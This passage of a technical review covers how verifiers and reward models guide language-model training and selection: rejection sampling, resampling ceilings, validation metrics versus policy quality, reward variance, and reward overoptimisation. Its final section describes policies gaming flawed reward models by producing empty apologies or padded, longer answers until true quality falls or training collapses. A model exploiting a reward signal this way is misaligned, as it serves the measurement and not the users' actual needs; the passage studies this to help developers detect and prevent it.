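Dorner and colleagues also connect rejection sampling with reinforcement learning. Suppose the reward is 1 if an answer passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, and training subtracts a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. If $p_0(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the starting model, the best possible policy gives it a probability proportional to

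$$p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Every answer that passes gets the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, and every answer that fails gets a factor of 1. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the distribution approaches the one that rejection sampling produces, where answers that fail have probability 0 and answers that pass keep their relative probabilities.

In the running example, the best policy for $\beta = 0.5$ is right 29% of the time. For $\beta = 0.1$ it is right 57% of the time, the same as rejection sampling, and weakening the penalty further makes almost no difference. Dorner and colleagues suggest this may explain why Xiong and colleagues had earlier found that fine-tuning a language model on its own accepted answers could compete with reinforcement learning on the same reward.

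The proposition describes the best policy, which training may not reach. A real policy uses the same weights for all prompts, so learning from one prompt can improve or worsen its answers to others. The limit also depends on keeping a small penalty. Without one, every policy that writes only passing answers earns the maximum reward, including one that always repeats the same bad answer. During training, a policy can also start to write answers that the starting model almost never wrote, and the measured rates may not hold for those answers.

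This result holds only for a fixed threshold, where the ceiling is the precision at that threshold rather than the limit set by the ROC curve's slope at the origin. If the reward is the logit $z$ itself, the factor $e^{z/\beta}$ keeps growing with the score, so a weak penalty concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring answers, much as best-of-N does when N is very large.

### Ceilings on resampling

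If bad answers sometimes pass a fixed threshold, drawing more samples cannot raise accuracy above the precision at that threshold. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit for code. As the verifier, they used the original tests from two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They then used the much more thorough tests of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to decide which programs were correct. They drew at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

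Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were more likely to fail the thorough ones. For several weaker models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so these models could not match that accuracy with any number of samples.

Stroebl and colleagues also considered wrong programs that do harm, for instance through a security flaw. If a correct answer has value 1 and a wrong one does harm $c$, returning an answer is worthwhile only if its chance of being correct exceeds $c/(1+c)$. That is 50% if the harm equals the benefit and 80% if it is four times as large. In their simulations, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even with no penalty for computation. The problems that still have no passing program after several attempts tend to be hard, and programs that pass on hard problems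 are more often wrong, although precision on any one problem doesn't fall with more attempts. For some weak models and large harms, the best number of attempts was zero.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, turned the ceiling into a measure called verifier gain. It is the verifier's precision minus the accuracy of the model that writes the answers. For one prompt, this equals

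$$\frac{\pi(1-\pi)(T-F)}{T\pi+F(1-\pi)}$$

The numerator is the gain from best-of-2 when the verifier only accepts or rejects, because $2\,\text{AUC}-1$ then equals $T-F$. Dividing by the acceptance rate multiplies this gain by the average number of draws. In the running example, best-of-2 gains about 5 percentage points and unlimited resampling gains 47.

Lu and colleagues tested the measure on all 144 pairings of 12 language models, with each model serving as both solver and verifier. The solver made up to ten attempts at each problem, and if the verifier rejected them all, the last one counted. Verifier gain correlated much more strongly with the actual improvement when the solver had ten attempts than when it had three. This is expected because verifier gain measures the long-run limit.

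The size of the verifier gain can still be misleading when precision is computed over a whole dataset. Suppose a verifier accepts every answer to a prompt with 90% good answers, and a random tenth of the answers to a prompt with 10% good answers. If both prompts have the same number of answers, 83% of the accepted answers are good, compared with 50% of all answers, so the verifier gain is 33 points. But resampling still returns a good answer 90% of the time for the first prompt and 10% for the second, the same rates as without the verifier.

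The larger study covered 37 models and nine benchmarks. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from a different model family. Better solvers were more accurate verifiers overall, but they were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, so higher verification accuracy did not bring a larger gain from self-checking. One possible reason is that some models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues found signs of this in 96% of Qwen3's outputs but only 1 to 2% of Llama 3's.

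*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* also requires the returned answers to stay close to the policy's normal output, by limiting the average ratio between an answer's probability after selection and its probability under the policy. With rejection sampling, this ratio equals the average number of draws. That number is 9.5 in the running example, so rejection sampling cannot meet a limit below 9.5. The paper's alternative sometimes returns answers that the verifier rejected. With a limit of 4, it needs 6.1 draws on average and returns a good answer 38% of the time.

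As the limit loosens, the gap between this method and the best policy the limit allows grows at first, because a perfect verifier could make better use of the extra freedom. The gap can then shrink if the verifier accepts fewer answers than are actually good. Finally, it stays constant at one minus the precision, or 43% in the example, the same ceiling Dorner and colleagues found for a fixed threshold. Experiments with Qwen3 models followed this pattern.

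### Choosing a threshold and a number of samples

Because the ceiling and the chance of finding any acceptable answer both depend on the threshold, the best threshold changes with the number of samples. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives a formula for a system that draws N answers and returns a random one of those that pass. Its success rate is the precision multiplied by the chance that at least one answer passes:

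$$\frac{T\pi}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = T\pi+F(1-\pi)$$

In the running example, ten samples give a success rate of 38%, well below the ceiling of 57%, because a third of the time no sample passes. On SWE-bench Verified, a software agent solved 32.5% of problems with one attempt and no verifier. Requiring a verifier score of at least 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct solutions and the agent had no second attempt. The paper's planning method estimates the verifier's error rates from a small labelled sample. It used no threshold for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

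When the system returns the highest-scoring answer, what matters is the precision at the top of the scores, which may be higher or lower than the average precision above the threshold. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from several verifiers gave 86 to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for accepting answers by a vote of language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method reached about 43%, less than the 46 to 49% from asking a single judge.

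Asking more judges raises the ceiling only if it increases the ratio $T/F$. On MATH-500, a majority vote of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so the vote usually accepted them too. The average ceiling per problem hardly changed. On GPQA, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy with 64 samples by 4.8 percentage points.

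The paper also tests how well a small pilot predicts results with many more samples. With a simulated accept/reject verifier and 32 pilot samples per problem, its forecasts for up to 8,192 samples were off by 1.9 percentage points on average, while a power law fitted to the early results was off by 7.6. This is consistent with the proof that early results cannot predict later ones, because the method estimates the verifier's error rates instead of extending the accuracy curve. For top-score selection on SWE-bench, where the result depends on the highest scores, its forecasts were worse than the power law's. Replacing the measured upper tail of the scores with that of a normal distribution turned an overestimate of 5 points into an underestimate of 7.

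A new policy changes the error rates too. Across 17 models on HumanEval+, the paper found that between 1.5% and 31% of wrong programs passed the original tests, and the rate was higher for stronger models. Stroebl and colleagues' finding that passing programs from weaker models are more often wrong can also be true, because stronger models write far fewer wrong programs. For example, if a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 88% of its passing programs are correct. If a strong model is right 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is 95%.

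Reward models show a similar effect at a fixed threshold. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B passed more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter version. When the threshold for each policy was set so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this was true of only nine. The stronger model's answers generally scored higher, whether right or wrong, so a developer who changes the policy should at least set the threshold again on newly labelled answers.

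## Do better validation scores give better language models after training?

For best-of-N, the ROC curve for a prompt can be used to calculate how often the selected answer is good. There is no such formula for reinforcement learning, because the policy's answers change during training and the result also depends on the training algorithm. Researchers have therefore trained policies with many reward models and compared the results with the reward models' validation scores. More accurate reward models tend to produce better policies, but not reliably, especially with reinforcement learning. Most of these studies measure accuracy on pairs of answers to the same prompt, which is closer to within-prompt ROC-AUC than to a good/bad classifier's accuracy at a threshold.

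### Ten reward models, each taking a turn as the truth

Nobody can compute the true quality of millions of answers, so Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used reward models as stand-ins for it. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on the same roughly 105,000 comparisons, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. They measured pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs from RewardBench that the copy and the true reward put in the same order.

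The researchers optimised the same Llama model against each reward model in two ways. One was best-of-N with 1,280 answers per prompt. The other was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, without a KL penalty. They measured success as

$$\frac{V(\text{copy}) - V(\text{start})}{V(\text{truth}) - V(\text{start})}$$

where $V$ is the average true reward of the answers from the policy optimised against the copy, from the starting policy, and from the policy optimised against the true reward. A result of 0.6 means that the policy achieved 60% of the improvement it would have made with the true reward.

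| Relation between accuracy and policy result | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The Spearman and Kendall correlations compare two rankings and equal 1 if the rankings are identical. The Kendall correlation is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A value of 0.66 means that the more accurate of two reward models gave the better result about 83% of the time, and 0.47 means about 73%. The mean reciprocal rank measures how well a developer would do by always choosing the most accurate reward model. It counts 1 if that model's policy ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. Choosing at random among nine reward models would average 0.31.

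Policies optimised against reward models of similar accuracy could still differ widely. Some of this is probably noise from PPO. Wen and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same reward models to study the KL penalty. Without a penalty, the Spearman correlation was 0.48, compared with 0.61 in the first analysis, and they do not explain the difference. With a penalty of 0.05, it was 0.67. They attribute the improvement to more stable training, but it is not much larger than the gap between the two results without a penalty.

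They also worked out what the relationship should look like in a simple case. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If its pairwise accuracy is $a$, each point by which optimisation raises the score brings on average

$$\sin^2\big(180^\circ \times (a - 0.5)\big)$$

points of true reward. This is about 0.10 at an accuracy of 60%, 0.35 at 70%, 0.65 at 80% and 0.90 at 90%. An improvement from 70% to 80% is thus worth about three times as much as one from 50% to 60%. Real results did not always follow this curve. With one reward model as the truth, the true reward hardly fell under stronger best-of-N selection, whichever copy made the selection. With another as the truth, it fell noticeably for nearly all the copies, even though their accuracies were similar.

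The correlations of 0.75 and 0.61 are probably higher than a developer should expect in practice, because these ten reward models differed only in their share of random label errors. In another best-of-N experiment, the reward models differed in how much of the training data they had learned from, and the correlation was much lower. Wen and colleagues suggest that it was lower because those reward models were too similar in accuracy. The reward models a developer has to choose between are often that similar too.

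Accuracy was a slightly better predictor when each prompt had more answers. With five answers instead of two, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. When the total number of answers was fixed, adding answers per prompt generally helped more than adding prompts. When the number of human comparisons was fixed, the benefit was smaller for best-of-N and insignificant for PPO, since sorting five answers takes several comparisons. Good/bad labeling needs only one label per answer, so the result for a fixed number of answers is more relevant to it. Expected calibration error had almost no relation to the outcome, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO.

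### Which measures matched human votes

Experiments with a simulated truth don't show whether people would prefer the resulting policies. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, using nine public reward models. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt and reward model, they took the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and a rejected answer from a random position in the model's ranking. They then trained nine copies of the Llama model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous language models, cast 12,190 votes on the results.

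Before training, Frick and colleagues measured the reward models in two main ways. They computed pairwise accuracy on 16,038 earlier votes from the same website, and ROC-AUC on answers with single labels. Four language models each wrote 32 answers to questions from five benchmarks, and a program marked every answer correct or incorrect. Before pooling the answers, the researchers rescaled the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1. This removes much of the difference in level between easy and hard prompts, so the result is closer to within-prompt ROC-AUC than an ordinary pooled figure.

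| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Mean ROC-AUC on correctness | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.682 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.615 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.602 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.619 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.599 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.602 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.547 | 1173 |
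| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.620 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.605 | 1172 |

The Llama model without this extra training scored 1178. Each score has a 95% interval of about 10 points either way, so four of the nine reward models brought no measurable improvement. On the usual Elo scale, the 44-point gap between the best and worst policies means the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst.

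Frick and colleagues conclude that accuracy on human votes was the best predictor, and that ROC-AUC had the highest correlations among the measures of correctness. From the figures in the table, the Pearson correlation with Arena score (a measure of how closely two quantities follow a straight line) is 0.71 for accuracy and 0.63 for ROC-AUC. With only nine reward models, the 95% intervals are very wide, from about 0.09 to 0.93 for accuracy and from −0.06 to 0.91 for ROC-AUC. Without the two reward models at the top and bottom of both measures, the correlations fall to 0.44 for accuracy and 0.13 for ROC-AUC, so the case for ROC-AUC depends almost entirely on those two models.

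Accuracy also had an advantage in this test, because the earlier votes, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. It also partly measured a preference for long answers. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which evidently scores longer answers higher, agreed with 59.8% of the human votes, more than three of the nine reward models did, including OffsetBias, whose policy came fourth. The baseline's mean ROC-AUC on the correctness labels was 0.474, slightly below chance, so ROC-AUC reveals a weakness in scoring by length that accuracy mostly hides.

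Other measures predicted the final scores less well. How closely a reward model's ranking of 20 well-known language models matched the voters' ranking had almost no relation to those scores. Among these strong reward models, higher RewardBench scores were even associated with worse policies. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories of prompts was more informative than its average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that this is because a policy can exploit any weak area. However, they compared many ways of combining the categories on only nine reward models, so the 0.80 is likely to be somewhat too high.

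DPO is also a less demanding test of a reward model than reinforcement learning. The reward models only had to rank answers that the starting model had already written, and never scored the new kinds of answer that the policy learned to write. The size of the gap between scores didn't matter either, because the training data recorded only which answer was preferred.

### Can a reward model be too accurate?

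*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), reports that the best language models came from training with moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. Its setup is the closest to that of the good/bad classifiers described here, because it measures accuracy as binary classification of single outputs.

The researchers used QA-FEEDBACK, a dataset of long answers to ambiguous factual questions, with 3,853 training examples. They trained classifiers to judge relevance, factuality and completeness, and varied the number of training steps. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, from 64% to 77% for factuality and from 44% to 70% for completeness. Completeness may have been measured differently, since the paper gives no F1 for it and the completeness reward is a rescaled number instead of a verdict. They then used these classifiers as reward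 models to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, with PPO. For every task and model size, the best result came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

The design doesn't support a general rule that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies. Three other reward models judged the policies, with accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71%, about the same as the best reward models being tested. Judges that are wrong about 20 to 30% of the time can't reliably show that a policy trained with an equally accurate reward model is worse.

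Chance also makes the best policy likely to come from a moderately accurate reward model, because many reward models are moderately accurate and only one is the most accurate. If ten reward models led to equally good policies and only noise decided their ranking, the most accurate one would come first one time in ten. The paper shows its results as surfaces without error bars, and its settings list a single random seed.

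The researchers varied accuracy by training the classifiers for different lengths of time, so accuracy was also tied to training time. The factuality classifiers were trained for between 2 and 1,256 steps. A classifier can hardly have learned anything in two steps, so the lowest accuracy, 64%, may be roughly the result of labelling every output the same way. Longer training can also change how many outputs a classifier accepts. The relevance and factuality rewards added a fixed amount for an accepted output and subtracted the same amount for a rejected one, so such a change would affect the policy directly, even if accuracy stayed the same.

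Chen and colleagues attribute their result to overfitting and the pattern of rewards. The reward models that produced the best policies gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality. Their policies stayed closer to the starting model for relevance and moved further away for the other two tasks, so no single mechanism fits all three. The experiment adds another case in which the reward model with the highest held-out accuracy did not produce the best policy. The researchers note that using one dataset and one family of policies limits how far the result applies.

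### Why a policy learns slowly from nearly equal rewards

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer reason why accuracy can mislead. Accuracy, which is pairwise here too, depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. Reward variance measures these distances. It is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to one prompt, and it equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random answers.

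The effect is easiest to see in a policy that has a separate adjustable logit for every answer. Without a KL penalty, the gradient for the logit of answer $y$ is

$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average reward on prompt $x$. Suppose the policy writes a good answer half the time and a bad one the other half. If the rewards are 1 and 0, the gradients are 0.25 and −0.25. If they are 0.51 and 0.49, the gradients are 0.005 and −0.005. Both reward models have perfect accuracy and a ROC-AUC of 1 on this prompt, but the policy starts learning 50 times more slowly from the second. The reward variance is 0.25 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second.

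Razin and colleagues prove a more general result for policies that write one token at a time, as language models do. The time needed to raise the average true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\Big(\text{average reward variance over the training prompts}\Big)^{-1/3}$$

when training starts. If the variance is eight times smaller, this minimum time is twice as long. The proof has to rule out a slow start followed by rapid progress. It shows that when the variance is low, the gradient is not only small but also grows slowly.

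From this they derive that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model from which learning takes arbitrarily long, and an almost completely inaccurate one from which it is fast. The first ranks answers correctly but gives nearly equal scores to all those the policy is likely to write. The second ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores one very good answer much higher than the rest, so the policy quickly learns to write it. The result assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate logit for each answer. It shows that accuracy alone doesn't guarantee fast learning, but it doesn't show that inaccurate reward models are usually better.

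Halving all the scores reduces their variance without changing their order. For example, four answers with scores of 8, 4, 2 and −2 have a variance of 13. Halving gives 4, 2, 1 and −1, with a variance of 3.25. Pairwise accuracy and ROC-AUC don't change because they depend only on the order, and classification accuracy doesn't change either if the threshold is zero. But every difference in reward is half as large, so plain gradient ascent without a KL penalty takes twice as long.

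Such a change is easy to undo. The developer can double the learning rate, which Adam largely does automatically, and halve any KL penalty. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on the same scale before comparing variances. The remaining differences in variance come from how far apart a reward model scores the answers that this policy writes. A wide margin between fluent answers and gibberish, for example, does not help train a policy that never writes gibberish.

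### The experiment on reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixes of answers. The share of prompts with on-policy answers, meaning answers by the policy they were about to train (a version of Pythia-2.8B), ranged from 0% to 100% across the five models. The other prompts had answers from UltraFeedback. The researchers treated a published reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth and used it to label all the pairs. A sixth reward model was a version of ArmoRM with the same rankings but smaller differences between the scores.

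| On-policy share of training prompts | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (the truth) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They trained the policy for six epochs with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of other answers to the same prompt. The true reward rose much more slowly with the compressed ArmoRM than with less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than ArmoRM did. If training continued long enough, the true reward levelled off sooner with the imperfect reward models, and sometimes fell.

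After one epoch, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the increase in true reward, while on-policy accuracy had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation depends on the compressed ArmoRM, which the researchers made to separate the two properties. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation of 0.999, and a developer would have got the same ranking from either. Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers would have given a different ranking, since it was lowest for the reward model with the highest on-policy accuracy.

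High variance does not guarantee a better language model either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained on it gained the most in the reward it assigned, but not in true reward, because it was too inaccurate.

### What normalising within a prompt leaves

GRPO usually divides the advantages by their standard deviation, which cancels any rescaling of the rewards for a prompt, even if the scale differs between prompts. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 then produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, so the perfectly accurate reward model in the two-answer example no longer makes training slow.

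Normalisation does not remove noise in the scores, however. Suppose good answers to a prompt score 0.51 on average and bad ones 0.49, half the answers are good, and irrelevant features such as length add variation with a standard deviation of 0.05. Correctness then accounts for only about 4% of the reward variance. After normalisation, the average advantage is about +0.2 for a good answer and −0.2 for a bad one, while the irrelevant features typically move a single answer's advantage by about 1. If the noise is normally distributed, the within-prompt ROC-AUC is 0.61. The weakness is therefore visible in validation, so ranking within prompts should be a better guide to training when the algorithm normalises the rewards.

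Normalisation also preserves the relative distances between scores. If four answers score 3, 2, 1 and 0, the second-best gets a normalised advantage of +0.45. If they score 1, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, the order is the same, but the second-best gets −0.55 and the worst −0.60. The policy then moves away from the second-best answer almost as strongly as from the worst. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also hold for GRPO, which suggests that the effect they found does not depend only on the scale of the scores.

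They prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, however close together its scores are.

### Testing on the right answers, prompts and policy

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to predict practical results better than pairwise tests do. It contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, and about 70% of them are previously unreleased questions from real users. In five of the areas, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, which amounts to a small best-of-N test. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. A reward model that orders 80% of pairs correctly would pick the correct answer about 61% of the time if its scores for correct and incorrect answers were normally distributed.

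The sixth area, Ties, also tests the distances between scores. Its questions have several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the correct answers. Suppose "red" gets 3, "green" gets 1 and "brown" gets 0.5. The order is right, but a policy trained on these scores has four times as much incentive to prefer red to green as to prefer green to brown. Both differences increase reward variance, although only the one between green and brown separates a correct answer from an incorrect one.

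Malik and colleagues report a strong correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results, and describe the benchmark as a helpful signal for PPO. They warn against choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning by its score alone, because results can be much worse if the reward model and the policy come from different model families. The theory of reward variance offers one possible reason. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward model can be better than another for one policy but worse for a different policy, if each reward model separates only answers that one of the policies tends to write. In their experiments with Pythia and Llama policies, which of the four public reward models worked best also depended on the policy.

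In the DPO experiment, using a reward model from the same family as the policy did not always give better results. All the policies were Llama models, and the one trained with InternLM2-7B did better than those trained with three reward models that have Llama in their full names. A high benchmark score did not guarantee a better policy either. Skywork-Gemma-27B scores 75.8 on RewardBench 2, among the best results that Malik and colleagues list, but the policy trained with it did no better on Chatbot Arena than the untrained Llama model.

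The studies seem to disagree about whether the test answers should come from the policy itself. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit. For best-of-N, the Spearman correlation was 0.64 with test answers from the Llama model they optimised and 0.75 with RewardBench's original answers. For PPO, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.61. But their ten reward models were all trained on the same answers and differed only in label noise, which probably lowers accuracy on all kinds of answers. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different kinds of answers, and accuracy on one kind poorly predicted accuracy on another. Reward models compared in practice usually differ in training data too, so testing on the policy's own answers is the safer choice.

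The test prompts should also resemble those the system will be used on. For best-of-N, Wen and colleagues found that results on mathematics prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.24 with accuracy on code prompts. For PPO, the correlation between accuracy and results on mathematics prompts was only 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt changes the policy's answers to others. Paraphrasing more of the test prompts steadily weakened the correlation for PPO but affected best-of-N less.

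### What a gain in validation score predicts

If a reward model clearly gets better at ranking the policy's own answers to suitable prompts, that is good evidence that the answers it selects in best-of-N will improve, at least when N is close to the values tested. When a reward model chooses the pairs for DPO, the best-supported predictor of how good the trained policy will be is the reward model's pairwise accuracy on judgments by the kind of people who will use the policy, though this evidence comes from only nine reward models.

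For reinforcement learning, a higher validation score is a reason to try a reward model first, but not to assume it will produce the best language model. Before training, a developer can sample perhaps 16 answers to each of a few hundred training prompts, put the candidate reward models' scores on a common scale, and compute each model's reward variance for each prompt. Labelling some of the answers shows whether the variance reflects quality. Short training runs with the best two or three candidates are a better basis for the final choice than another point of accuracy, provided that people or an independent check judge the results.

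There is less evidence on the usual metrics for good/bad classifiers. Wen and colleagues and Frick and colleagues compared the widest range of measures, but neither group tested whether F1 or ordinary pooled ROC-AUC predicts policy quality. A developer who raises F1 from 0.79 to 0.82 therefore can't use these experiments to estimate how much the policy will improve.

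## Why can a reward model with good validation scores be exploited?

Validation scores average a reward model's errors over answers that the policy wrote before it was trained on the reward model's scores. Training then moves the policy towards the answers that the reward model scores highest, including some that it overrates. Overrated answers that were too rare to affect the validation scores can therefore become common.

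### Two misjudged answers in 5,000

Suppose a developer tests a good/bad classifier on 5,000 held-out answers, half of them good. Two of the bad ones apologise at length and never address the question, and the classifier calls both good. Correcting these mistakes would raise accuracy by 0.04 percentage points and ROC-AUC by at most 0.0008. If such answers make up 0.04% of the policy's output, another sample of 5,000 would have a 14% chance of containing none.

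Now suppose the developer uses the logit as the reward. The empty apologies get a logit 4 higher than all the other answers, which for simplicity have the same score. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the odds of an empty apology by $e^{4/\beta}$:

| Strength of the KL penalty | Factor on the odds | Share of empty apologies |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0.04% |
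| 1 | 55 | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 2,981 | 54% |
| 0.25 | 8.9 million | 99.97% |

Training gives the policy many chances to produce such answers. In a run with two million answers, like the one by Ziegler and colleagues, about 800 would be empty apologies even if the policy never changed. Best-of-N is less vulnerable, because it needs about 1,700 samples per prompt for an even chance of drawing an empty apology.

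*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case in which a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy produced more and more such answers until training collapsed.

A developer can try to predict this by giving more weight to the held-out answers that the trained policy will favour. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes evaluating a policy trained with a KL penalty in this way, as a prediction problem with exponential weights on the starting policy's answers. But the weights soon become too unequal to be useful. With $\beta$ at 0.5 in the example, the two apologies have more than half the total weight, and the 5,000 held-out answers are about as informative as seven equally weighted ones.

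### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements of this effect. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept 10% of the pairs for testing, and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each trained model, using best-of-N or PPO, and tracked both the score from that model and the true reward.

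Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The true reward changed by

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$, which is not the KL penalty here, describes how quickly further optimisation undoes it. With best-of-N, the true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ 0.2, the peak would be at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples per prompt. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

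The reward model's own score keeps rising after the true reward peaks, so it can't show where the peak is. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the true reward declined more slowly. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did barely better than chance. Training for four epochs instead of one left the true reward unchanged, while one epoch on four times as much data raised it substantially. A policy five times as large gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence.

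Random noise in the scores can't explain the decline. In the simple case that Wen and colleagues worked out, where the noise is independent and normally distributed, the true reward grows more slowly than the score but never falls.

Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers outside the range of the training data. If longer answers are better throughout that range, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. A feature can also accompany quality without causing it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.

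### Lower validation loss, but not always a safer reward

Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data. They found weak support for this in their results with 1,000 samples per prompt.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found a counterexample in a similar experiment with open models. They trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on the same data and changed only the random seed, which set the scoring head's initial weights and the order of the data. The validation losses differed slightly. The reward model with the highest loss did not overoptimise in best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 samples, while others with lower losses did.

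These results are compatible because Gao and colleagues compared reward models of very different sizes, trained on very different amounts of data, so their losses covered a wide range, while Coste and colleagues compared nearly identical ones. A large improvement in validation loss is probably a good sign, but a small difference in loss between two training runs is a poor reason to trust one of them under heavy optimisation.

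The amount of training data may be a better guide to how far a developer can push the policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analysed a simple model in which answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

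Let $K$ measure how far the policy has moved and $M$ be the number of comparisons. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, moving the policy further does not increase the true reward and risks overoptimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons raises that limit by only about 0.7.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and training much smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each smaller model, they recorded the highest true reward over many values of N. The square root of $\log M$ explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in this peak, although $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest reward models. They also tried reweighting a fixed set of answers, but did not train any policies or use human labels. The theory covers comparisons, so the constants could differ for good/bad labels.

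### Length as a substitute for quality

Much of a reward model's apparent success can depend on one superficial feature, such as answer length. Singhal and colleagues trained policies with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT, with human judgments of long answers to questions; Stack Exchange, with upvotes on technical answers as labels; and RLCD, with artificial preferences about conversations. To separate the gain due to longer answers from the rest, they grouped answers of similar length and compared rewards before and after training within each group.

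| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
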